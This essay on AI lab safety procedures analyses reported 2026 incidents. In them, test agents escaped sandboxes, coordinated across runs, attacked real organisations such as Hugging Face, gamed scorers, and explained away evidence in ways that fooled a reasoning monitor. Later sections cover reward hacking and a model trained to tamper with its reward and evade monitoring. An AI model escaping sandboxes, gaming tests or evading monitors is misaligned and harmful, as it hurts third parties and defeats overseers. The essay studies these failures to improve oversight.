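Engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle came back safely, the erosion seemed more acceptable. By the night before the launch, the burden of proof had reversed, and engineers who wanted to wait were expected to prove that flying was unsafe. The people who approved the launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe.

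Barkett and colleagues see similar pressures in AI labs. Companies compete to be first and treat the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety. Safety staff may know things that never reach decision-makers, and developers largely set and enforce their own standards.

In the invented plan, the log might often fall 90 seconds behind for some mundane reason, so the team would get approval to allow two minutes, and later ten. After several evaluations ended without trouble, managers might approve starting with five agents, and then with all 50. Every change would be signed, so a year later the staff would still be complying exactly with the plan, even though its original writers would have refused to approve it in that form.

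This objection is serious, and it resembles the weakness in exact compliance that the loss of Thresher exposed. But the evidence is more mixed than the paper suggests. Barkett and colleagues write that normalization works through following rules, not breaking them. Yet in their own account of Three Mile Island, operators had drifted from the written procedures through informal workarounds, which exact compliance forbids.

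The Boeing 737 MAX, their third case, fits better. Boeing gradually gave a piece of flight-control software more power over the aircraft, and each change was assessed and judged acceptable. Two of the aircraft crashed. Exact compliance may protect a lab against drift in what its operators do, but it doesn't stop managers from gradually changing what they approve.

Kroll and colleagues cite Chernobyl as another disaster in which no one disobeyed the rules, and write that the investigation found no deviation from procedure. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that the operators ran the test at 200 megawatts when the test programme specified 700.

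Barkett and colleagues chose their cases because investigators had documented them well, and say that the cases show how the process works but not how often it ends in failure. They also concede that what they observe in AI labs is also consistent with organisations learning under difficult conditions. They propose a partial test based on when a lab revises its published safety policies. Revisions should follow new safety information if the lab is learning, and competitive events if it is normalizing deviance. A lab could apply the same test to its experiment plans by checking whether it tends to loosen limits after good evidence or just before deadlines.

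In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) draw a similar lesson from the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster, where formal compliance had let people overlook uncomfortable facts. They want AI labs to engage with emerging risks and warn against "superficial adherence to predetermined safety procedures". The naval rule was never meant to be followed superficially, but a lab could easily copy the checklists and leave out the years of training, as Rickover's fellow admiral tried to do.

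### Staged testing and the Apollo programme

Barkett and colleagues would resist drift in approvals by putting the burden of proof back on the people who want to proceed. Their proposal is about releasing models. They argue that a lab should move to the next stage only with positive evidence that it is safe, and that the authority to halt should be independent of the authority to ship.

*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* makes a similar case from NASA's Moon programme. Apollo 7 tested the command module in Earth orbit and Apollo 8 went into orbit around the Moon. Apollo 9 tested the lunar module in Earth orbit, and Apollo 10 took one to within 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface without landing. Each mission had to meet set criteria before the next could go ahead, and every phase had an abort procedure. Separate organisations handled design, testing and mission assurance,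 and review boards could halt progress.

After a fire on the launch pad killed three astronauts in January 1967, NASA stopped crewed flights for twenty months and redesigned the command module. The essay proposes that AI labs should likewise meet defined safety criteria at each level of capability, and that an independent body should be able to stop them.

Fairly little about the Moon landing remained unknown by July 1969, though the comparison is attractive because a landing was about as novel as an experiment can be. NASA could not rehearse the whole landing, but crews had already practised most of its parts in space.

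But the essay simplifies this history. NASA had planned to test the lunar module in Earth orbit before sending anyone to the Moon, but the module was late, so managers sent Apollo 8 without one. This contradicts the essay's claim that NASA skipped no step and moved no milestone to suit the schedule. The twenty-month halt applied only to crewed flights, and NASA kept launching uncrewed rockets during it. The Soviet Union also suspended crewed flights, for about 18 months after a cosmonaut died in April 1967, although the essay contrasts it with NASA as a country that didn't stop after its failures.

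Some better evidence supports this general approach. According to NASA's ASK Magazine (2013), the failure rate of robotic spacecraft fell from around 50 per cent to between 5 and 10 per cent after NASA introduced systems engineering in the 1950s and 1960s. Systems engineering made teams communicate with each other and put their designs through formal reviews. Engineers also began adding backups and testing equipment in space-like conditions, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. Wernher von Braun's rocket team achieved very high reliability while avoiding systems engineering altogether.

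NASA's experience with Apollo didn't prevent the Challenger launch 17 years after the first landing, so a lab would have to keep defending its stages against people who want to merge them. The stages also have to resemble each other. Apollo 10's lunar module flew in the same gravity and vacuum the next crew would face. In the invented plan, an hour with one agent can show that the switch works and the log arrives. But it may show very little about what 50 agents will do if they find a way to exchange messages, so staff should be slowest to approve the increase from five agents to 50.

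## What the AI testing incidents of 2026 show

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should each have been working alone found a way to exchange messages on a shared message board during a hacking test. Around 700 of them went on to attack the model host Hugging Face. OpenAI announced this on 21 July. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had also broken into real organisations. Within a week of OpenAI's announcement, agents in a test at the UK AI Security Institute also took action against real people and organisations.

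In some of these cases, nobody had done or checked a step that people already knew was necessary. In others, staff saw a warning, but no rule required them to stop. A few of the dangers were unforeseen. Most of the evidence comes from organisations describing their own failures, and knowing how July ended makes the warnings of May and June easier to interpret than they were at the time.

### OpenAI's warnings, from May to July

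The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require a model to exploit a software flaw and return a string of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the tasks in sandboxes with the models' usual safeguards off. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but agents could fetch software packages from a server that OpenAI hosted for this purpose and that could reach the internet. Many sandboxes used the same server and password.

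In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives enough dates to follow what its staff saw and decided. Times are in UTC.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team noticed an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access, during training | OpenAI reports no stop |
| 27 June | A security tool detected network scanning. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the package server as a message board and as a route into the network | On-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run |
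| 5 July | The server had crashed under the agents' activity the night before. Responders found that an intruder had administrator control of it | They took it offline, cancelled the agents' passwords and blocked the weak points they had found |
| 7 July | A rebuilt server had been running since the day before | Cyber evaluations restarted |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the previous day | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
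| 19 July | At 12:03 the security tool flagged unusual use of the server's accounts | At 17:37 responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored | They told Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation completely |
| 25 July | The investigation was continuing | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible |

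The agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July, at most about a day after the restart. By 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

So the accounts of a sighting in late May and an alert in June that stopped nothing are both correct. OpenAI is less consistent about how much they should have mattered. It writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but uses "should have" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post published the same day.

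The responders of 27 June knew about the message board, but OpenAI says the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know that it existed or what it meant. Its existence was the most important fact, and at least two groups of staff had seen it before the restart. A lab's head can't read every alert the way Rickover read every ship's reports, but somebody needed to connect the May sighting with the June one.

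A duty to stop would plausibly have helped on 27 June. Each sandbox should have been separate from the others, and the responders had found agents passing notes between them, which clearly didn't match the expected result. In the on-call staff's defense, scanning a network is normal for an agent in a hacking test. The reports describe the alert that came before a disaster but leave out similar alerts that came to nothing, and OpenAI doesn't say how many of those there were. If the test's plan had listed messages between sandboxes as a stop condition, the staff would not have had to judge how serious they were.

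A stop in June might still have changed little. OpenAI did stop the evaluations in July, after a server crash forced it to, and the team repaired the flaws they had found. When the evaluations restarted two days later, the agents used a different flaw. Under the rule for critical experiments, nobody may add more fuel until everyone has understood the effect of the last addition. That rule would have kept the evaluations off for longer, because by 7 July the responders could explain how agents had taken over the server, but those in charge had not asked why agents in separate runs were cooperating.

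The May sighting may have been the better chance to intervene, since OpenAI was still training new models. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded agents for probing the systems around them, and that this behaviour increased during one of the runs that produced the model mainly responsible for the July incident. Engineers could have stopped training in May and gone back to an earlier checkpoint. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when staff noticed a model in training writing notes to a reviewer nobody had mentioned and gaming a reward for honesty. They discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from a checkpoint that predated the behaviour. Nobody can say whether doing the same in May would have prevented the July incident, but the lost training time would have been minor compared with what followed.

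Even the final stop, on 19 July, was slow, with five and a half hours passing between the alert and the first attempt to halt the runs. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including passwords, and took control of a machine underneath their own.

Some of the damage that day also came from material that earlier agents had left in the server's storage. Agents based on a different model, in a separate run, found a signing key and forging code there and used them to regain administrator access. Ending a run had not put the system in a safe state. OpenAI staff also reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work with that family of models, but another copy turned up and they shut it down on 29 July. A shutdown procedure would need an up-to-date list of what is running, as well as a way to stop it.

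### What METR and Redwood Research found

OpenAI brought in METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Three researchers from the two groups spent six days at the company, with access to more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 complete records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

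Many of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had tasks that nobody could complete, because the flaw they had to exploit could not be exploited. Agents worked out how to generate the flag for any task within hours of finding each other. They then spent days on a problem that didn't exist, because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version did not check this.

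OpenAI describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. A team that expected cheating when planning such a test would naturally guard the answers, but if METR is right, that would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

The investigation was only partly independent. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. The researchers also had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read most of the records. More importantly for a question about procedures, the agreed scope excluded how OpenAI's staff responded, and nearly all the records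 date from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's own account is therefore the only source for the sequence of human decisions in May, June and July.

### Dangers that OpenAI had not foreseen

Exact compliance would have helped very little here, because the agents escaped through flaws in the package server that neither OpenAI nor the server's developer had known about. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox. An engineer could have followed an exact procedure for confirming isolation on 7 July, tried every outside address on her list, and found them all closed. The records show that three early attempts to reach the internet through the rebuilt server all failed.

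Exact compliance could have helped less directly if the approved design had been stricter. Agents could not have exploited the shared server if the design had left it out, and OpenAI has since removed it from its research sandboxes. But that decision belongs to the people who design the test, and an operator following the steps could not have made it.

The impossible tasks are a harder case. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. ExploitGym had also warned that some tasks might be impossible. METR points out that it isn't always easy to tell whether a flaw can be exploited, and a lab that removes every task no model has solved will lose the ones that could best show a new model is stronger. Removing the impossible tasks is therefore less simple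 than it seems in hindsight. For some of them, even an exact-looking step such as "confirm that each task has a solution" would be a research project.

It would be easier to give agents an acceptable way to give up. OpenAI now says it is rewarding models for recognising broken tasks and stopping safely.

Whether these dangers were unforeseen depends on the date. In April, probably nobody at OpenAI expected agents in separate runs to share passwords and divide up the work. By the end of June, staff had twice seen them exchanging messages. Once staff notice a danger, the lab needs a way to stop the runs in response.

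### Anthropic's open sandboxes

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began reviewing the records of its own hacking tests. It stopped all cyber evaluations that same day, as soon as reviewers saw signs that a model might have reached the internet. This is how a duty to stop should work, because suspicion was enough to halt the tests. But Anthropic began the review only because of another company's accident.

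Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents they had found by the next day. In one, a model had to attack an invented company that shared its name with a real company's website. The model couldn't reach the invented target, so it attacked the real one and got into a database containing several hundred rows of customer or other working data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the third, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

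All of this happened in tests built by an outside partner, Irregular. Each model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic does not say which company was supposed to ensure isolation, and it's quite possible that they had never settled the question. Anthropic has chosen to approach the repairs as if the responsibility were its own. Rickover's view that nobody is responsible when several people share a job fits this case better than it fits any other incident of 2026.

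No one seems to have checked for the error. Anthropic says that validating every route to the internet before the tests, and watching the logs during them, would have helped to reveal it sooner. It admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

The error lasted longer than Anthropic first thought. In July, Anthropic dated the earliest incident to April. It later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in records that its first search had missed, so the error had gone undiscovered for about six months. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as bad.

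This is the best evidence for exact compliance in any of the incidents. The route out of the sandbox was open, so the models didn't need an unknown flaw. An engineer who tried to reach an outside machine from the sandbox should have found the route in minutes. Hindsight matters less here because people who build sandboxes already knew they should be closed. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

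Mythos 5 reached the internet with passwords it found inside the exercise, so an engineer who tested only the machine where the agent started might have found no internet access and signed the form. The check would have to cover every machine the agent could reach, including those it was supposed to break into. There is also no sign that anyone broke a procedure. The companies seem to have had none for this, and exact compliance can't help until someone has written the step down.

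Checking the setup would also have been far more effective than reading the results. The first review covered 141,006 runs and found harm in six. Reviewers who read a random tenth of those records would have had a slightly less than even chance of seeing any of the six. A test of each run's connections would have caught every run with an open route, whether or not the model did any harm.

A stop condition could have limited the damage too. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours of active work. Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about its 30th action and did not publish the package until about its 1,400th. There was plenty of time for a monitor to end the run on first contact with an outside machine, but no such monitor was running.

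A lab can't leave the model to decide whether to stop. The research model in the third incident stopped by itself once it concluded that its target was real, but when Anthropic reran it from points in the same record, it continued the attack most of the time. The January incident is stronger evidence because, according to Anthropic's summary, the model broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

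In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It later decided that the models had also been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that the internet was real. If anything, this makes isolation more important, because clearer instructions might have been enough to prevent the harm if the models had been honestly mistaken.

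### The UK AI Security Institute's runs

UK AISI's tests ran from 25 to 28 July. The institute reports that it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and that in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, describes the most serious as an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. In its technical paper, quoted by Willison in *Incident Report*, the institute counts two challenges rather than one, and says that the attempts were unsuccessful and, as far as it knows, harmed nobody.

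The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so following the plan exactly would not have changed what the agents did. A stricter check of the sandbox would have confirmed that everything was working as intended.

A duty to stop is more promising but much harder to define. In a sealed sandbox, any contact with the outside is a breach, and software can detect it without understanding what the agent is doing. When the agent has open internet access, a person or program has to distinguish reading a public web page from preparing an attack. A team could make this easier by listing the sites an agent may visit, or by requiring a person to approve anything it sends.

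The institute contained the incident quickly, within about an hour of discovering it, but if the discovery came on 28 July, agents had been taking these actions for up to three days. Running the test in stages might have revealed the problem earlier. If staff had begun with ten runs chosen at random and read all the logs before continuing, they would have had a little under a 60 per cent chance of finding at least one of the bad runs.

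This danger was foreseeable, because OpenAI had announced its own incident four days before the tests began. Even without knowing exactly what an agent would do, the institute's staff could have asked what was the worst it could do with a live connection and no safeguards, as a research reactor's reviewers ask about an experiment. The likely answer was an attack on a stranger's computer, and such an attack had just been in the news.

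### What the labs changed

Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to certain practices, and says it follows them too. By default, cyber evaluations run in a sandbox with no internet access, and staff verify the configuration before each one. Before a series of runs, testers have the model try to escape the sandbox under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. They also confirm that each challenge can be solved in principle. The prompt has to give limits as instructions, such as not to use the internet, rather than as claims about the environment that may turn out to be false. A monitor given these limits ends the exercise and alerts a person if the model goes outside them.

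Some of these practices are less strict than the check before every evaluation. For instance, partners should "ideally" run the escape test inside a second sandbox. This flexibility may be sensible while everyone is still learning, but a partner in a hurry could skip such a step and still claim to have followed the practices.

Anthropic has added software to its own sandboxes that detects escape attempts and unexpected internet access, blocks the action, ends the task and then alerts a person. This software worked reliably when Anthropic tested its new monitors on the records of the incidents. A different monitor, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated as true the model's claim that everything was simulated. In a sealed sandbox, a plain rule about network contact has the advantage that nothing the model writes can affect whether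 the rule is triggered.

Anthropic had already tried a longer pause before any of this became public. By the spring of 2026 its teams were producing training environments faster than they could review them. In April it froze changes for about a month to the environments in use, rebuilt the system behind them, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review before returning to training. Reviewers flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for faults such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could obtain by cheating.

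Anthropic suspects that this work prevented worse incidents, which is plausible but hard to test. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept faulty environments in training too long. The freeze gave people time to investigate, but a reviewer who wanted an environment back in use could still find a reason to dismiss a warning. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing warnings.

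OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning in all training by reinforcement learning and all evaluations that give tools to its more capable models. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the system finding something worrying, and the most serious alerts page them at any hour. The main change is that OpenAI now expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop, whereas staff facing the same uncertainty under the new rule would be expected to pause it.

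An agent can do a lot in thirty minutes. On 11 July, agents posted Hugging Face's internal passwords on the message board 26 minutes after first extracting them. OpenAI is working on software that would end an evaluation if the people it pages don't respond, and it eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic in severe cases. It says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be a little optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors for its investigation using what it had learned from this incident, and the next one may look different.

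OpenAI has promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. In principle, these rules address the mistake of 7 July. The company also restarted training more gradually. On 26 August it was still delaying its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it did smaller ones to see how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked.

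The labs' own announcements are the only source for almost all of these changes. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to independently investigate its four incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR will have access to records from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. This could show outsiders more about what staff knew and decided than METR's six days at OpenAI did.

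## Which AI lab activities suit an exact procedure

The rules that OpenAI and Anthropic adopted after the summer of 2026 mostly cover evaluations and reinforcement learning, but labs do plenty of other work. The five conditions for an exact procedure can help sort that work too: the steps are known, each step has a stated result, the operator can see a mismatch in time, there is a safe place to stop, and the work is repeated often enough to correct the document.

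An exact procedure suits a task that meets all five conditions well. If people can't know the result or the later steps in advance but can limit the worst that might happen, they need an experiment plan. In the remaining work, each step depends on what the previous one found, so a detailed procedure would probably soon be wrong and people need expert judgement instead. The expert still has to follow the lab's other rules, so someone diagnosing a fault may choose her own tests but may not open the firewall to run them.

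| Activity | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checking isolation before a test | Exact procedure | Every connection should fail, and the sandbox is still empty if one succeeds |
| Granting access to a model's weights (its stored parameters) | Exact procedure | The steps are the same each time, and it is safe to refuse until someone has checked |
| Switching safeguards off and on | Exact procedure | A fixed set of forbidden requests will show whether the safeguards are working, and "on" is the safe state |
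| Restarting a training run after a hardware fault | Exact procedure | Faults are frequent, and the checkpoint survives a failed restart |
| Confirming that graders can't see a model's reasoning | Exact procedure | Changing the reasoning should not change the score |
| First response to an incident | Exact procedure | Staff can rehearse a shutdown but have no time to invent one |
| Running a scheduled capability evaluation | Experiment plan | The steps are familiar, but a low score may come from a weak model or a poor test |
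| Admitting a new training environment | Experiment plan (borderline) | Most checks are routine, but reviewers can't list every way to cheat |
| Trying a new training method | Experiment plan | Nobody knows the result, but staff can start with small runs |
| Open-ended red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) | Experiment plan | Attackers need freedom to choose their methods, but not their targets |
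| Diagnosing unstable training | Expert judgement | Each test depends on the last, and a pause costs only time and money |
| Interpretability research (studying what happens inside a model) | Expert judgement | The questions keep changing, and researchers can usually work on a copy that has no tools |
| Releasing a model | Expert judgement | A failed test can rule out a release, but a pass doesn't settle the question |

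Each verdict applies to the main part of the task, and most tasks contain parts that would get a different verdict. The verdicts come from reasoning about the conditions, since labs publish little about their daily work. A lab with better instruments might reasonably change one or two verdicts.

Sometimes a lab has to change how it works before a procedure can control anything. An engineer with permanent access to a model's weights can copy them at any time without anyone else's approval. Anthropic has reduced the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to systems that hold weights or customer data. An engineer without permanent access has to ask, so the lab can require a named approver, an end date and a log entry. Deciding which jobs need access still takes some judgement, but a manager can make that decision when writing the policy.

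The step people are most likely to forget is probably switching safeguards back on after an evaluation, because the interesting work is over by then. A procedure can end the evaluation by restoring the safeguards and then sending the model a few forbidden requests to check that it refuses them. Anthropic is also building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than it intends.

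### Restarting a run after a hardware fault

Meta published unusually good counts of what goes wrong during training in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, its report on a model trained in 2024 on up to about 16,000 chips. Over 54 days of the run, there were 466 interruptions. Engineers had planned 47 of these, for maintenance or a change of settings. The other 419, about one every three hours, were unexpected, and confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78 per cent of them. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times because software handled the rest, and over 90 per cent of the run's time still went to useful training.

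A restart meets the conditions about as well as anything in a lab. The software removes the failed machine, loads the last checkpoint and continues, and the model's error should return to roughly its previous level. If it doesn't, the run can stay paused while someone investigates. Restarts are also frequent, so a flaw that showed up in one out of a hundred would have appeared about four times in those 54 days.

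Meta attributed six of the interruptions to silent data corruption, in which a chip returns wrong numbers without reporting an error, and it may have missed other cases. A restart procedure only helps once somebody knows that the run has gone wrong, so the lab also needs to routinely test chips that seem healthy.

People used to do more of this work by hand. Meta trained an earlier model, OPT-175B, on 992 chips over about two months and published the engineers' logbook. *OPT: Open Pre-trained Transformer Language Models* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports at least 35 manual restarts and estimates more than 70 automatic ones. For a manual restart, engineers paused the run, tested the machines, set aside the faulty ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. They handled about a third of the restarts themselves, against fewer than 1 per cent of the interruptions in the Llama 3 run.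 The two counts aren't exactly comparable, since a manual restart may be quicker than a "significant" intervention, but the difference is large.

### How a task moves from judgement to procedure

The OPT engineers had a harder problem when the model's error shot up and stayed up. They tried several changes partway through the run, including switching to a different training algorithm and back. They found that the run could recover if they went back to an earlier checkpoint and made each adjustment to the model smaller. They then noticed that two internal readings tended to go wrong at about the same time as the error, and began using them to choose the checkpoint. This gave them the beginnings of a rule linking particular symptoms to a remedy.

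Google's engineers made more progress with PaLM, a larger model. *PaLM: Scaling Language Modeling with Pathways* (Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues, 2022) reports about 20 sudden jumps in error. Each time, the engineers restarted from about 100 training steps before the jump and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of data, and the error did not jump again at the same point. To test whether bad data had caused the jumps, they trained on some of the skipped batches again from a different checkpoint. No jump occurred, so bad data alone could not have been the cause.

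A lab can therefore have a usable procedure for something it doesn't understand, but this is risky because nobody knows when the remedy will stop working. Twenty successes out of 20 are also weaker evidence than they seem, since a remedy that failed at random 14 per cent of the time would still have about one chance in twenty of working 20 times in a row. I would let staff use such a remedy by rule up to two times, and call in an expert if the error jumps again after the second attempt.

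Usually an expert solves the problem first and writes down what she did, including what didn't help. A colleague tries her notes on the next case and finds what she left out. The notes are ready for approval once someone who wasn't there the first time can follow them and they state what that person should see after each step. Later, software may take over the steps, as it did with restarts.

OpenAI used failures it had seen in a model built for long tasks to develop new tests, and found that doing better on those tests led to safer behaviour once the model was in use. Someone must first have recognised that each failure was one, but running the tests afterwards takes much less insight.

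Interpretability may be starting to move in this direction. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Goodfire, an interpretability company. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, an assessment by thezvi, a blogger who follows the industry closely, Goodfire's main work there will include monitoring and debugging training runs. If some measurement of a model's internals reliably warned of trouble, staff could watch it like any other gauge. Researchers would first have to find such a measurement and learn how often it is wrong.

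A task that has come to suit an exact procedure can also stop suiting one. For example, a new kind of chip may break a restart procedure that has worked hundreds of times. A lab should probably put an expiry date on its exact procedures, as the NRC's old guide did for repeated experiments, and end them early when the equipment or the model changes substantially.

### Keeping a model's reasoning away from the graders

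Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Monitors check this text for signs of a plan to cheat. During training, the grader, which is the software that scores the model, should not have access to the text. If it does, the model may get higher scores by writing reasoning that looks innocent, which would make the monitors much less useful.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out early guidelines for large reinforcement learning runs. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that one guideline is to keep automated graders from seeing the model's step-by-step reasoning.

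Even in a highly experimental training run, whether a grader can see the reasoning is a simple factual question. An engineer can print what the grader receives and read it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* also suggests a test that software could run at scale. The software would take random attempts from training, change only the reasoning, and have the grader score them again. If the grader can't see the reasoning, the scores should stay the same, apart from the grader's usual variation.

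Anthropic nevertheless exposed the reasoning in about 8 per cent of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.6 had already had a separate exposure that affected fewer than one sample in 10,000. Anthropic also exposed the reasoning of an older model, Opus 4, apparently because it hadn't made clear whether it wanted to avoid doing so. It later traced the accidental exposures it found in spring 2026 to several misconfigurations in the software behind its training environments.

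Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI then built a system to detect it, scanned its past training runs and found that some of its graders had received the reasoning of recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI concluded that this was unlikely to have done much damage.

Redwood Research thinks that reading 100 random samples of the graders' input would probably have caught Anthropic's larger error, if the reader knew what to look for. That error affected 8 per cent of episodes, so the chance of 100 samples missing it entirely is about 1 in 4,000. If an error affected only one sample in 10,000, reading 100 would find it about 1 per cent of the time, and a 95 per cent chance of finding it would require about 30,000 samples. A person could read 100 samples in an afternoon, but software would realistically have to check 30,000.

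It would have taken an estimated few hours to notice the problem in the earlier models, and one person a couple of weeks to build a process to catch most faulty environments before training. Redwood Research guesses that many teams were building environments in parallel and that no one was directly responsible for making sure they all avoided the mistake. It calls this wild speculation, but it would be a common way for a known rule to fail.

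Redwood Research also says these lapses may not be typical of Anthropic's safety work, because Anthropic didn't rely much on the chain of thought in its claims about risk. Following the rule perfectly wouldn't guarantee honest reasoning either. Training that rewards a model only for its visible answers can still affect how it reasons, and a new model can learn bad habits from text that an older one wrote. An exact procedure can keep the chain of thought from the grader, but researchers still have to find out whether that is enough to keep the reasoning honest.

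### Anthropic's late evaluations

A scheduled evaluation seems an obvious fit for an exact procedure because it has a due date, a list of tests and a threshold. Anthropic tried roughly this approach from September 2023 under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of public commitments to test its models and protect against the dangers it found. The policy required tests each time the computing used for a model grew fourfold, and every three months to catch later improvements.

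In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic reported that it had not always followed the policy exactly. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late, though it said it had used the extra time to improve the tests. It had been unclear about how and where staff should record changes to its provisional tests. Some evaluations may also have lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do, such as asking it to reason step by step or keeping the best of many answers. Anthropic judged that all of these issues posed minimal risk.

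Under the naval rule, all of this would have gone into a report. The delay is the easiest to fix, because it would not have been a deviation if somebody with authority had approved three more days beforehand. Staff can also follow an exact procedure for recording changes to a test.

The missing techniques are a bigger problem and the main reason I would put evaluations under an experiment plan. A model can get a low score because it is weak or because staff tested it badly. The score looks plausible either way, so the person running the test can't tell which happened. A procedure can require every technique on a list, but each new model may need one that isn't on it. A plan can at least set aside time for an expert to try to beat the official score, and require staff to investigate if she does so easily.

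Anthropic concluded that its policy needed more flexibility and that it needed to track its compliance better. Both conclusions are reasonable, though any organisation can improve its compliance record by loosening its rules. The October 2024 version lengthened the three-month interval to six months and gave staff a way to report possible violations anonymously. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy around published safety roadmaps and risk reports, and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

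Extending the interval after a year of trying to meet it could be an ordinary correction to the procedure, if the extra time produced better tests. But dropping the commitment to stop, on the grounds that a competitor might not, has little to do with whether the procedure worked.

### A borderline case: new training environments

An engineer has to get a new training environment through review before adding it to the next run, and most of that review could follow an exact procedure. A reviewer confirms that the task has a solution, that the scoring rule gives full marks to a correct answer and none to an empty one, and that the grader can't see the reasoning. Since its freeze in April 2026, Anthropic has required rewards and environments to conform to an agreed specification, which makes it much easier to say what each check should find.

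The remaining question is whether a model will find a way to cheat. Reviewers can test for the cheats they know, but a model makes far more attempts than any reviewer. If a cheat turns up once in 10,000 attempts, a trial of 200 attempts would have about a 2 per cent chance of finding it. At that rate, a training run of 100,000 attempts would produce it about ten times, and the actual number would be higher because the scoring rule rewards the cheat and the model would learn to repeat it.

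To test the effect of training environments that allow cheating, Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 real ones. In each, a model had cheated during training or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. The researchers then tested the model in simulations where another AI model played the part of the computer systems. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox, attacked simulated outside companies, tampered with its own reward and repeatedly tried to get round safety monitoring. Anthropic's released models didn't behave as badly in the same hacking simulations.

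Flawed environments probably made up a far greater share of that model's training than they would of an ordinary run, so the experiment doesn't show how many a lab can tolerate. It is still a good reason to treat admitting an environment as more than paperwork. The plan might include a short trial, in which the model trains on a new environment and software checks its attempts, before the environment joins the main run. It would also name the checkpoint staff would return to if a cheat appeared.

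I call admitting a new environment borderline because it may stop being an experiment once that type of environment is familiar. If a team has admitted 500 coding environments built from the same template, and later monitoring has repeatedly found the same three cheats, the team could reasonably admit the next one through an exact procedure that checks for those three. It should not use an exact procedure to admit the first environment in which a model controls a web browser.

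A high volume of work can undo this progress. Anthropic began building tools to catch bad training behaviour after its staff noticed only late in training that Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to cheat. The tools grew from a handful of classifiers into an automated review of every environment, but a person still had to decide on each environment the software flagged, which helped to create the backlog that led to the April freeze. When work arrives faster than people can review it, a lab will either build up a backlog or start approving items without proper review.

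### Approving a training run and releasing a model

OpenAI wants structured safety documents before any large reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that an activity's risk is acceptable. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because more capable models keep behaving in new ways.

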